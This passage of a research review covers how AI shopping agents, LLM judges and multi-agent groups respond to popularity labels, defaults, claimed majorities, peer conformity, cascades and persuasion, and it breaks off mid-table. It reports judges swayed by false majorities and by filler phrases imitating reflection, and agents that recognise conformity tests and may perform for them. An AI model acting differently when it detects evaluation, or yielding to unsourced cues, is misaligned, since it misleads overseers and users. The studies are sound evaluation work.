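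The explanation of defaults has some independent support. Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models at different levels of reasoning effort. A product's position in the list affected the agents' final choices mainly at lower effort. Position resembles a default because an agent can follow either one without considering the product itself.

Decision models may keep a preselected product because they assign the highest probability to clicking through to the next category, without favoring that product over the other. The experiment can't distinguish this from a preference for the product, because both end with the same product in the basket.

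The explanation of labels fits the evidence less well. Fast agents usually follow a label, though they should mostly ignore it if it worked only through deliberation. Language models with reasoning off followed it 96% of the time, and decision models did so 75% to 96% of the time. A model processes the label in a single pass, along with everything else on the page. If it has learned from its training text to associate satisfied customers with good products, it can give the labeled product a higher score without writing out any reasoning. Kaltenpoth and colleagues allow for a learned association of this kind.

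Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, provide evidence that a model can respond to what a label means in a single pass. They showed models two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a sentence to one of them. Jev, answering without any written reasoning, chose the endorsed product in every trial when the sentence said that experts on that kind of product recommended it. When the sentence said that audio experts recommended a coffee machine, Jev did not choose that machine in any of 144 trials.

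The evidence is still consistent with a weaker claim, that reasoning can add somewhat to a label's effect in some models. Fast and slow agents also don't differ consistently in whether they follow the label or the default more often. Kaltenpoth and colleagues report that their decision models followed the default more often than the label, while language models on high reasoning did the reverse. But language models with reasoning off also followed the label more often (96% versus 92% for the default), so a lack of reasoning can't by itself explain why decision models favored the default. Kaltenpoth and colleagues caution against direct comparison because the models, the harness and the wording of the task also differed.

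### When following the label is reasonable

When two cartons of milk look equally good, choosing the one with more satisfied customers is sensible. The agents couldn't know that the researchers had assigned the satisfaction labels without regard to real satisfaction. Even an agent that gave the label almost no weight could choose the labeled milk every time, because it had no reason to prefer the other carton. Choosing the labeled option 98% of the time therefore doesn't prove that the agents made a mistake or show how much weight they gave the label.

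Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, found that labels act partly as tie-breakers. They gave 17 models pairs of products in an online store and added a short message to one product, such as "This product is a best seller!" They repeated the test with pairs that had the same rating, and again with the prices made equal too. The table shows the average increase, in percentage points, in the chance that an agent chose the product with the message.

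| Chooser | Ratings and prices differ | Same rating | Same rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13 | 22 | 53 |
| o3 | 8 | 19 | 48 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 42 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37 | 44 | 56 |
| People | 10 | Not tested | Not tested |

The messages had four times as much effect on GPT-5 when ratings and prices gave it no other reason to choose. The Paderborn experiment used pairs of similar groceries, so it may overstate how often a label would decide a purchase between products that differ more clearly. When ratings and prices differed, the messages swayed nine of the 17 models less than they swayed the human participants.

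These figures are averages over ten messages, only two of which were about popularity. Some of the others offered a real advantage, such as a second product free. All the models wrote out their reasoning before each action, so the results show differences between models but don't measure the effect of turning reasoning on or off.

### How much more an agent will pay for a popular product

Buecheler and colleagues measured how much a label influences a model's choice by raising the price of the labeled product in steps until the model chose it only half the time. The extra price at that point is the measure of the label's influence. Every model had to answer with one word, "Left" or "Right", so all of them were working as fast agents.

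The method separates cues that look equally strong when prices are equal. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time for each of six cues, but the extra price it accepted ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Even when the added sentence was neutral and factual, GPT-4o chose that product in almost every equal-price trial, but it accepted a price only about 2% higher. A cue with very little influence can therefore produce a choice share near 100%, like those in the grocery store.

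For popularity claims about headphones, the models accepted these increases:

| Claim | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| A popular choice | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Chosen by over 1,000 customers | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Best-selling, chosen by over 10,000 | 12.9% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Number one best-seller, chosen by over 100,000 | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.4% |

GPT-4o would accept a price about $17 higher for $130 headphones if they were described as a best-seller with over 10,000 customers, even though the alternative had the same star rating, number of ratings and specifications. Sales might reflect a quality that the specifications leave out, and Buecheler and colleagues say that their measure does not by itself show an irrational bias. But a user who had asked for the cheapest suitable headphones would have paid more than necessary.

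The figures are a poor basis for ranking models. A model that reacts strongly to price will accept only a small price increase even if the label strongly affects its choices, which partly explains Claude Sonnet's low numbers. Jev's results also depended on the format. When it received the same products as structured data, the price increase it accepted for the claim of 10,000 customers rose from 2.0% to 10.8%.

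Tests with one correct answer can make an agent's mistakes easier to identify. In *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), five models chose between products using a rule that made one product the right choice. Adding reviews about features irrelevant to the rule more than doubled the probability of choosing the wrong product. The increase was 13.5 percentage points when that product failed a firm requirement, and 8.1 points when it met the requirements but cost more.

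The models were 19 percentage points more likely to choose the inferior product when shown a review that praised it, and 17 points more likely when the review criticized it. They seem to have responded mostly to the product being mentioned. The experiment shows that irrelevant text about a product, even negative text, can lead an agent to choose a product that fails the user's requirements. It tested only reviews, so it doesn't establish that a popularity label would have the same effect.

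### Ratings, review counts and badges together

Real shop pages usually show several popularity cues at once. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) uses a mock store called ACES to separate the effects of these cues. An agent sees a page of eight products and chooses one after explaining its reasons. For each of eight kinds of product, the researchers generated 500 pages and randomly varied the positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges, so a badge was unrelated to how good the product was.

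They then estimated how much each feature adds to a product's score. If a feature adds β to the score of a product that an agent would otherwise choose with probability p, the new probability is

p × e^β / (1 − p + p × e^β)

For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge multiplies the odds that a product is chosen by e^1.06, or about 2.89. A 10% chance of being chosen therefore rises to 0.289 / (0.9 + 0.289), or 24.3%. The table shows the same calculation for other features and models, always starting from 10%.

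| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| "Sponsored" badge | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

Doubling a product's number of reviews, the most direct measure of popularity here, helped it less than raising its rating by a tenth of a star. The store's own "Overall Pick" badge helped much more. With the badge, a seller could raise the price by 65% for GPT-4.1, 92% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 138% for Gemini 2.5 Flash without making the agent less likely to buy the product. A "Sponsored" tag made all three models less likely to choose a product, so a badge does not help merely by drawing attention.

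Allouah and colleagues revised the paper in December 2025. A later poster with the same title, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and reports effects in the same directions. Neither compares reasoning settings, so the differences they report are between models.

In all these stores, an agent had to guess much of what its user wanted, and stating a preference can change its choice considerably. When Allouah and colleagues told agents to prioritize price and ignore position, the agents became more sensitive to price and somewhat less influenced by the "Overall Pick" badge. Cherep and colleagues nearly eliminated the effect of their messages by telling agents that the user didn't trust expert recommendations. Telling agents only to ignore position worked much less well, and products at the top of the page kept their advantage.

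## Claimed majorities and accumulating popularity counts

An answer's popularity can be good evidence that it is right, but that depends on how the people or agents behind it made up their minds. Suppose seven peers all answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time. Each peer's answer then favors "yes" by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. If "yes" and "no" seemed equally likely beforehand and the peers worked independently, the odds that "yes" is right are

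1.5⁷ ≈ 17 to 1

If six of the peers copied the seventh, the odds are only 1.5 to 1, because the whole group contributes a single judgment.

Whether peers answered independently or copied one another can decide whether an agent should give up its own answer. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of "no", which is odds of 9 to 1. If seven independent peers say "yes", the combined odds are 17 to 9 in favor of "yes", so the agent should switch. If six of those peers copied the seventh, the odds of "yes" are only 1.5 to 9, and the agent should keep its answer.

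Agreement is much stronger evidence on a question with four options, because independent peers who are wrong would usually choose different answers. If each peer's errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, a peer's answer favors the chosen option over any one of the others by 0.6 / 0.133, or 4.5 to 1. Seven matching answers then give odds of more than 12,000 to 1 that the group is right.

An agent usually can't tell whether its peers are independent. Peers that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and a claim that most agents agree may be made up. But an agent that ignores every majority loses useful evidence, so a fair test needs correct majorities as well as wrong ones. Most of the experiments below used only wrong majorities. None of them let agents search, so their results concern reasoning or differences between models.

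### Judges told what most people prefer

A judge shows bandwagon bias if it favors an answer because someone claims that most people prefer it. Operators often use LLM judges to predict which answer people will prefer, so on a matter of taste, a true claim of this kind would be excellent evidence. The judge's mistake is trusting the claim when it comes with no source.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, compared two reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. They paired DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and R1-70b with Llama 3.3 70B. R1-70b is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that learned to reason from R1's output. Each model judged which of two answers was better, first without a cue and then with a false statement that most people favored the worse one. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost on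 four sets of preference questions.

| Judge | Reasoning model | Emerton | Orca | Py | Truthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 45 | 36 | 30 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 36 | 17 | 16 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 56 | 32 | 30 | 28 |
| R1-70b | Yes | 44 | 35 | 12 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | No | 11 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

Wang and colleagues' figures contradict their conclusion that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to bandwagon bias. DeepSeek-R1 lost less accuracy than DeepSeek-V3 on all four sets, and R1-70b lost less than Llama on three. They cite R1's large fall on the Emerton questions, from 73% to 37%, but V3 fell further, from 70% to 25%. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, lost the least on every set, so the choice of model mattered more than whether it reasoned.

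The false majorities lowered the judges' scores much less on questions with one correct answer. In mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology, the five judges lost between 0 and 4 points on average. R1's mathematics score fell from 92% to 82% after the claim, and V3's fell from 56% to 54%. Wang and colleagues describe reasoning models as more resilient on these questions, but R1 still led V3 after the claim because it was better at mathematics. Both reasoning models have identical figures for history and psychology, which may be a copying error.

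The number of changed answers is hard to interpret without knowing how often the judges change their answers when asked the same question again. GPT-4o changed 37% of its mathematics answers when the claim appeared, yet its accuracy rose by a point. The judges ran at a setting that makes their output vary, so GPT-4o might have changed many of those answers without the claim.

### Phrases that imitate reflection

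In the same experiment, text that only looked like reasoning could sway the judges. Wang and colleagues noticed that the reasoning models tended to prefer whichever answer came last, and suspected that the models treated the earlier text as reasoning and the later text as its conclusion. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers. The models then favored the later answer even more, although the phrase gives no reason to prefer it.

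Wang and colleagues call this preference for the last answer superficial reflection bias and describe it as a weakness of reasoning models, but DeepSeek-V3 shows a similar preference that is stronger than R1's. On the Emerton questions, V3 was right 93% of the time when the better answer came last and 39% when it came first, compared with 85% and 60% for R1. R1's gap was also smaller on the other three preference sets. The researchers suggest that similar training data may explain the resemblance between the two DeepSeek models.

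### The same judge with reasoning on and off

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as a judge of answers with reasoning switched on and off. When told that 90% of people thought one of the answers was better, the model kept 86.6% of its verdicts with reasoning off and 91.8% with it on.

Majorities may explain little of this difference. Jayarao and colleagues also tested an irrelevant sentence saying that one of the assistants volunteered at an animal shelter.

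| Added sentence | Verdicts changed, reasoning off | Verdicts changed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of people think this answer is better | 13.5% | 8.2% |
| This assistant volunteers at an animal shelter | 10.8% | 6.2% |
| Difference, in points | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The claimed majority changed only slightly more verdicts than the animal shelter did, and the difference was nearly the same at both settings. Reasoning seems to have made this judge steadier in general, with little effect on its response to majorities in particular. Some of the changes are probably random, but Jayarao and colleagues did not report how often verdicts changed when nothing was added to the prompt.

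### Decision models and the LLM judges of 2026

In their October 2026 comparison, Lukassen and colleagues corrected for random changes. They drew on CALM, a collection of tests for biases in LLM judges. To test for bandwagon bias, they used 439 questions and told the models that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse answer. Five of the eight decision models showed this bias, but none of the five LLM judges from 2026 did. A claim of 90% influenced every decision model more than a claim of 60%.

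As an LLM judge, Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance. Perplexity Decider and Clef, the two decision models built on it, changed 26 and 27 more per 100 than expected by chance.

The extra training or the lack of a written explanation may account for the gap. The layout of the request is a less likely cause, because Lukassen and colleagues tried three layouts and a decision model's average excess across all tests differed by at most 4.1 points between them.

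Other cues also affected the two kinds of judge differently:

| Cue | Decision models with a bias (of 8) | 2026 LLM judges with a bias (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The two answers swap places | 8 | 0 |
| A majority supposedly prefers the worse answer | 5 | 0 |
| The worse answer has a famous model's name on it | 3 | 0 |
| The better answer has extra padding | 3 | 5 |

The LLM judges did worse on padding because they marked down the longer answer even when it was better. Both kinds of judge reacted strongly to emotional tone. When the better answer was rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, in which case some of the verdicts against them would be reasonable.

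### Seven peers who are all wrong

Agents that work in groups often see one another's answers before giving their own. Experiments on this usually follow the method of the psychologist Solomon Asch. In the 1950s, he asked people to match the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the group in about 32% of these trials. When one actor gave the right answer, the rate fell to about 5.5%.

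Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open models nine sets of questions, including a text version of Asch's line-comparison test, science questions and logic puzzles. Each model saw seven peers give the same wrong answer. On average, the models switched from the answer they gave alone to the group's in 13.3% of trials when they answered directly and 6.7% when they reasoned in writing first. Because the same models were tested in both conditions, this is good evidence that reasoning halved conformity to wrong peers.

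Soffer and colleagues then told the models which group each peer belonged to. Some groups were meaningless (blue or green), while others separated AI systems from humans or one family of models from another. In some trials, they also added an ally who gave the right answer.

| Peers who give the wrong answer | Conformity, no reasoning | Conformity, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No group mentioned | 13.3% | 6.7% |
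| The model's own group | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| Own group, with an ally from the other group | 21.4% | 8.0% |
| Other group, with an ally from the model's own | 5.2% | 3.9% |

Following seven peers can be sensible if they seem independent, but the color of their group is no evidence of whether they are right. Without reasoning, conformity was 16.4% when the peers shared the model's color and 4.2% when they did not. Conforming less was better here only because the peers were always wrong. A model that discounts peers for their color would also discount them when they are right. Adding an ally from the other group made models follow their own group more often, whereas an ally made Asch's participants conform less. Reasoning removed most of these effects.

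### Easier to mislead than to correct?

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measured both how often wrong peers misled a model and how often right peers corrected its mistakes. If the peers were always wrong, a model that ignored them would get a perfect score. Four small open models answered 2,500 questions, saw the answers of six simulated peers and then answered again.

In the baseline group, three peers were right and three each gave a different wrong answer. Models changed 15.6% of their right answers to wrong ones after seeing this group, compared with 62.9% when all six peers agreed on a wrong answer. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers with the baseline group and 51.5% when all six peers were right. Unanimous wrong peers raised the rate of new mistakes by 47 percentage points, while unanimous right peers raised the rate of corrections by only 19.

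This comparison probably exaggerates how much easier it is to mislead a model than to correct it. The right answer already had the most votes in the mixed group, so adding three more was a smaller change than replacing them all with votes for a wrong answer. The questions a model gets wrong are also likely to be harder, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge.

The four models differed greatly, and those that were easy to mislead were mostly also easy to correct. Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its right answers when six peers were wrong and accepted 98.2% of corrections when six peers were right. Gemma-2-9B abandoned 18.4% of its right answers and accepted 5.0% of corrections.

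Step-by-step reasoning cut harmful changes from 63.9% to 36.5% when six peers were wrong, but it also made models less likely to accept a correction. Qu and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model's first reasoning stays in the conversation and supports its original answer, right or wrong. Asking models to reflect on the discussion and revise if necessary had a similar effect. Harmful changes fell to 41.2%, but useful corrections also fell, from 52.7% to 33.4%.

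### When reasoning helps with both

The largest test of this trade-off is by Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. They tested 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters and measured two things:

- Resistance is the share of a model's right answers that it keeps when all its peers give the same wrong answer.
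- Receptivity is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects when all its peers give the right one.

The questions came from MMLU (general knowledge and academic subjects), GPQA (hard science) and SimpleQA (obscure facts). Four unanimous wrong peers reversed 22.8% of right answers on MMLU, 54.8% on GPQA and 71.0% on SimpleQA. Within MMLU, models conformed less in subjects where they were more accurate (correlation −0.92), while model size made no clear difference. To exclude most lucky guesses, which are easier to reverse, Hussain and Nielbo looked only at right answers that the model had kept when faced with a single wrong peer. Four wrong peers still reversed 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

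Hussain and Nielbo then tried five instructions that were meant to reduce conformity but didn't ask for reasoning. Whenever an instruction clearly raised resistance, it also lowered receptivity. The strongest, a prompt called Reflection, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. An instruction they wrote to avoid this trade-off raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7. Within the conversation, a unanimous group looks the same whether it is right or wrong, so an instruction to stand firm applies in both cases.

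Whether such an instruction is worth using depends on how often the group is right. Let a be the probability that the model is right alone, and q the probability that a unanimous group is right. If these are independent, the Reflection prompt changes the model's accuracy by about

a × (1 − q) × 0.079 − (1 − a) × q × 0.153

For a model that is right 75% of the time, about the average on MMLU, this is positive only when q is below 0.61, so the prompt helps only if unanimous groups are wrong more than 39% of the time. It would probably do more harm than good in a team of competent agents.

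Asking the models to reason step by step before answering gave different results depending on the questions.

| Questions | Change in resistance | Change in receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, answers a model can work out | +7.2 | +9.6 |
| MMLU, answers a model must recall | +0.9 | −1.3 |
| GPQA | +4.7 | −10.0 |
| SimpleQA | +5.9 | −7.3 |

Reasoning improved both measures only in MMLU subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can work out the answer and so has evidence that does not come from its peers. Reasoning can't recover an obscure fact. On GPQA, where these models averaged only 36.9%, their attempts to work out the answers were often wrong. Hussain and Nielbo sorted the MMLU subjects after noticing the pattern, which can make a difference look more convincing than it is. But someone who knew nothing of the study sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way using only the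 written rule.

The trade-off also casts doubt on some remedies for bandwagon bias. When Wang and colleagues told judges to reach their own conclusions before considering what others thought, accuracy under a false majority rose from 47% to 66% on the Truthy questions. Since the majority was always wrong, a judge that had only become less responsive to any majority, right or wrong, would have shown the same improvement.

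Hussain and Nielbo expect search to work better than reasoning on questions of fact, because a document can supply independent evidence that a model can't derive by reasoning. They did not test this, so it is unknown whether a full slow agent would resist peers who are wrong and still accept those who are right.

### Counts that build on themselves

Unlike a claimed majority, which stays fixed, a sales count or number of likes grows as agents respond to it, so an early choice can influence many later ones.

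Economists described this process, an information cascade, in 1992. Suppose people choose between A and B one at a time, and each has a private hunch that is right 60% of the time. The first two follow their hunches and both choose A. The third has a hunch that favors B, but should still choose A, because two hunches outweigh one. Everyone who follows is in the same position, so a hundred choices of A would provide no more evidence than two hunches. The first two hunches are both wrong 16% of the time (0.4²).

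The Music Lab experiment, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006, tested how popularity counts affect people's choices. Participants could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. Some were split into separate "worlds" and saw how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song, while others saw no counts. Showing the counts made the songs' success more unequal, and different songs became hits in different worlds.

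In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 168,480 agents running on 13 models. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model could have seen them in training, and gave each agent a persona with its own musical tastes. Each agent saw the 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which, if any, to recommend. Each recommendation added one to the song's count before the next agent's turn.

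Each model had 17 worlds:

- One world of 1,440 agents showed no counts.
- Eight worlds of 720 agents showed counts, with the songs in random order. This is the weak-influence condition.
- Eight worlds of 720 agents showed counts and listed the most recommended songs first. This is the strong-influence condition.

Popularity could affect both which songs an agent chose to read and how it judged them. A good song with an unpromising title might get no recommendations because few agents opened it. Following the counts made some sense when choosing what to read, since an agent otherwise knew only a song's title. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read 12 songs instead of four, the agents herded less, but the main patterns remained.

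### How far the counts pulled agents from their own choices

Hashemi and colleagues measured herding with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of shares:

D = Σ p(i) × ln(p(i) / q(i))

Here p(i) is song i's share of all recommendations in a world with counts, and q(i) is its share in the world without them. D is 0 if every song has the same share in both worlds, and it grows as the shares differ more. The table illustrates D with three invented songs.

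| | Song A | Song B | Song C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No counts | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 |
| Moderate herding | 65% | 22.5% | 12.5% | 0.05 |
| Strong herding | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.20 |

Each share moves twice as far under strong herding as under moderate herding, but the divergence D is about four times as large. A ratio of two divergences therefore overstates how much further one group's choices moved than another's.

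Non-reasoning models diverged 2.4 times as much as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as much under strong influence. If D behaves roughly as it does in the table, the non-reasoning models' recommendations moved about one and a half to two times as far. This is consistent with a separate measure of how much a song's share varied between worlds, which was nearly twice as high for non-reasoning models.

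The 13 models together diverged about nine times as much as the people in the original experiment under weak influence and four times as much under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B exceeded it more than eightfold. The comparison is rough because the people listened to different songs, could sample as many as they liked and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. Hashemi and colleagues say that ruling out these differences as the cause would require a matched experiment with people.

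Early choices had lasting effects. Recommendations from the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than the song's appeal in the world without counts did. This was true of 12 of the 13 models under weak influence and all 13 under strong influence. Among people, early recommendations were the better predictor only under strong influence.

A cascade corrects itself if later choices move back toward what people or agents would have chosen alone. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and checked which half better matched the ranking from the world without counts. The later half matched better in 15 of the 16 human worlds. Among the language models, some worlds moved closer to that ranking and others further away, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. Reasoning models herded less but did not reliably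 correct themselves either. They might in runs of more than 720 agents.

### Reasoning or capability

The music experiment can't show that reasoning caused the difference, because the two groups contained different models. The five reasoning models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the eight others included GPT-4o mini and three versions of Gemma 3. The reasoning models were mostly more capable in other ways too. Across all 13 models, those with higher scores on a general index of intelligence diverged less, with a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence.

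GPT-5 nano is the most useful model for telling the two explanations apart because it reasons but is small. Under strong influence, every other reasoning model diverged less than all the non-reasoning models, but GPT-5 nano diverged at least as much as one or more of them. This suggests that capability matters, though one model is not enough to settle the question.

Experiments that vary reasoning within a model give mixed results. Reasoning halved conformity to wrong peers in the study by Soffer and colleagues, but in the grocery store of Halimeh and colleagues it slightly increased how often agents followed a popularity label. These results are compatible, because an agent can find evidence against its peers by reasoning about a logic puzzle, while two similar cartons of milk give it little to consider except the label. Song lyrics lie in between, since an agent can judge them but can't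 prove that one song is better. Running the same 13 models with reasoning on and off, in the models that allow it, would show how much of the difference reasoning explains.

### Agents that recognize the experiment

Asch's line experiment and the Music Lab study are famous, so models' training data probably includes descriptions of both. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audits 576 simulations of social behavior from 350 papers for this and other problems. The name stands for six requirements: varied agent profiles, real interaction, memory, minimal control by the experimenter, unawareness of what the experiment is testing, and comparison with real human data. At least 91% of the simulations failed to meet one or more of them.

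To test for unawareness, the audit gave six leading models the instructions from each simulation and asked what the simulation was meant to study. The models answered correctly 65% of the time overall, and about 84% of the time for simulations of conformity and peer influence. An agent that recognizes a conformity test may give the answer it associates with such tests, whether that means following the group or making a show of resisting it. More capable models may recognize these tests more often. This could have affected the comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models in the music experiment, but nobody has measured whether it did.

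The audit also repeated an earlier experiment on herding, in which an agent read how many others had chosen each answer. In the new version, the agent took part in a discussion and had to work out the others' opinions from what they wrote. The odds that the agent changed its answer were about 1.5 times as high when the prompt stated the counts instead. *The PIMMUR Principles* treats the original herding as largely an artifact of the design. But a discussion also makes the size of the majority harder to see and may give reasons for each side, so the smaller effect doesn't prove that the agents had recognized the original experiment.

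The music experiment avoids some of these problems. Its counts came from the agents' own recommendations, its agents had varied personas, and Hashemi and colleagues compared the results with human data. The audit's criticism also applies mainly to researchers who use agents as stand-ins for people. Online shops and social networks do display counts, so an agent's response to a stated number matters to anyone who sends it there, even if a person would respond differently.

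## How arguments move each agent, and how convincing its own output is

An argument gives an agent reasons it can examine before changing its answer, whereas a claimed majority gives it only others' opinions. Reasoning ought therefore to help the agent accept good arguments and reject bad ones. Slow agents also produce their own arguments, writing long answers with reasons and sources that people and other agents may believe whether or not the answers are right.

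### Harmful and useful changes

The persuasion rate is the share of attempts after which the target gives the answer the persuader argued for. It counts both harmful changes (right to wrong) and useful ones (wrong to right).

Suppose an agent and a user disagree on 100 questions. The agent is right on 60 and the user on 40. The user argues every time, and the agent gives way on 15 of the 60 it had right and 20 of the 40 it had wrong. The persuasion rate is 35%, and the agent's accuracy rises from 60% to 65%. If it had given way on 30 of the 60 and 5 of the 40, the persuasion rate would still be 35%, but its accuracy would have fallen to 35%.

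### Whether reasoning makes a target harder to persuade

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, had seven models try to persuade one another in pairs. Three of them (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan-7B) could run with reasoning on or off. For the factual part, the researchers used only MMLU questions that the target had answered correctly, and told the persuader to assume a particular wrong answer was true and argue for it, so every successful persuasion replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

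Switching on the target's reasoning lowered the persuasion rate by an average of 3.4 points when the persuader sent only its argument, and by 10.4 points when it also sent its own reasoning. The same models ran with reasoning on and off, and none could search, so this is evidence about the effect of reasoning. The right answer was always option A and the wrong one always option D, which may have affected the rates. Swapping the two positions changed the rates but not the pattern across models.

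Telling an ordinary model to think step by step also made it harder to persuade, but less so than built-in reasoning did. The two methods ran on different models, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

A target can also reason its way into a mistake. On a question about which animals' influenza viruses have caused most pandemics, the persuader argued for "humans" because a virus must adapt to people before it can cause a pandemic. In its reasoning, the target went through these points one by one, stopped considering where the viruses had come from, and answered "humans".

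Targets were easier to persuade on matters of opinion. In one test, Zhao and colleagues had targets rate their support from 1 to 5 and measured how far they moved toward the persuader's position, as a fraction of the full distance. When Qwen2.5-7B was the persuader, Hunyuan-7B moved 0.53 of the way with reasoning on and 0.87 with it off. Zhao and colleagues highlight this result, but with the other three persuaders, turning reasoning on or off made a difference of 0.04 or less. The evidence that reasoning protects against persuasion is therefore stronger for facts than for opinions.

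### Detailed rebuttals and casual objections

Zhao and colleagues started from right answers, so they could not measure changes from wrong to right on factual questions. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) measured changes in both directions. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions after reasoning in writing. The researchers then challenged each model with a conflicting answer from another model. The challenged model had been right in about half of the cases, and whenever it was wrong, the challenge gave the right answer.

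Some challenges used a formal tone and contained all, half or none of the other model's reasoning. Others imitated a user's casual remark. In a separate condition, the model saw both answers side by side and chose between them as a judge. The table gives averages for the eight models. Its last column shows the share of changes that would be useful if half of the original answers were wrong.

| Challenge | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Useful share of changes |
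|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, answer only | 16% | 32% | 66% |
| Formal, half the reasoning | 34% | 52% | 60% |
| Formal, full reasoning | 45% | 66% | 59% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43% | 65% | 60% |
| Casual remark on one point of disagreement | 38% | 59% | 61% |
| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% | 55% |
| Both answers side by side | 31% | 56% | 64% |

Presenting a wrong answer with a full line of reasoning overturned almost three times as many right answers as presenting the wrong answer alone. The models responded somewhat to the quality of the arguments. Another model scored 319 pairs of arguments, giving each argument a mark out of 25. On average, successful rebuttals scored 0.9 points higher than the answers they overturned, while unsuccessful ones scored 2.6 points lower than the answers they failed to overturn.

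The most persuasive challenge, "The answer should be C", gave no reasons. It overturned 76% of right answers, compared with 16% for a formal challenge that also gave only an answer. Kim and Khashabi attribute the difference to casual assertiveness, but the formal prompts also told the model to take its earlier analysis into account. A model may also treat the casual sentence as an instruction from its user.

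When told "Are you sure? I think the answer is C", GPT-4.1 gave up 10% of its right answers and Llama 3.3 70B gave up 89%. Every model reasoned in writing before its first answer, so the experiment compares wordings and models but does not measure the effect of reasoning.

### Models that judge legal arguments

A judge hears an argument from each side, so it can no longer easily give way to whoever spoke last. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of each case. Suttle and Lillis then compared ten pairs of model judges. Each pair was the same model or two closely related ones, with one judge using more reasoning than the other.

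These cases have no agreed right answer, so Suttle and Lillis measured how much a judge's decision depended on which model had written each argument. If two advocates win m₁ and m₂ of their n cases against each other, the judge's persuadability is

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

The advocates are assigned sides at random, so a judge that ignores their arguments should give each about half the wins and score near 0. The score is 0.25 if one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases, and 0.5 if one always wins. The judges' average scores across all pairs of advocates ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate won about 58% to 70% of cases on average.

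Reasoning had no consistent effect on these scores. When advocates had only the facts of the case to work from, more reasoning lowered the score in four pairs of judges, raised it in five and left it unchanged in one. Most of these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

A low persuadability score can also mean that a judge is deciding almost at random. When advocates had only the facts, GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest score of any judge, 0.09. But 58% of its verdicts changed in a follow-up test that reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. With medium reasoning, its score rose to 0.14 and the share of verdicts that changed fell to 31%. The model improved because it responded more to the arguments and less to their order, although the score alone makes it look worse.

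Suttle and Lillis then tested what happened when only one side argued. Each judge first decided the case without arguments, then received an argument for the other party. In some trials it also saw its own first decision, as it would in a conversation. These are the average shares of decisions that changed across the ten pairs:

| What the judge saw | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
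| Facts and the opposing argument | 55% | 56% |
| The same, as a reply to its own decision | 63% | 55% |

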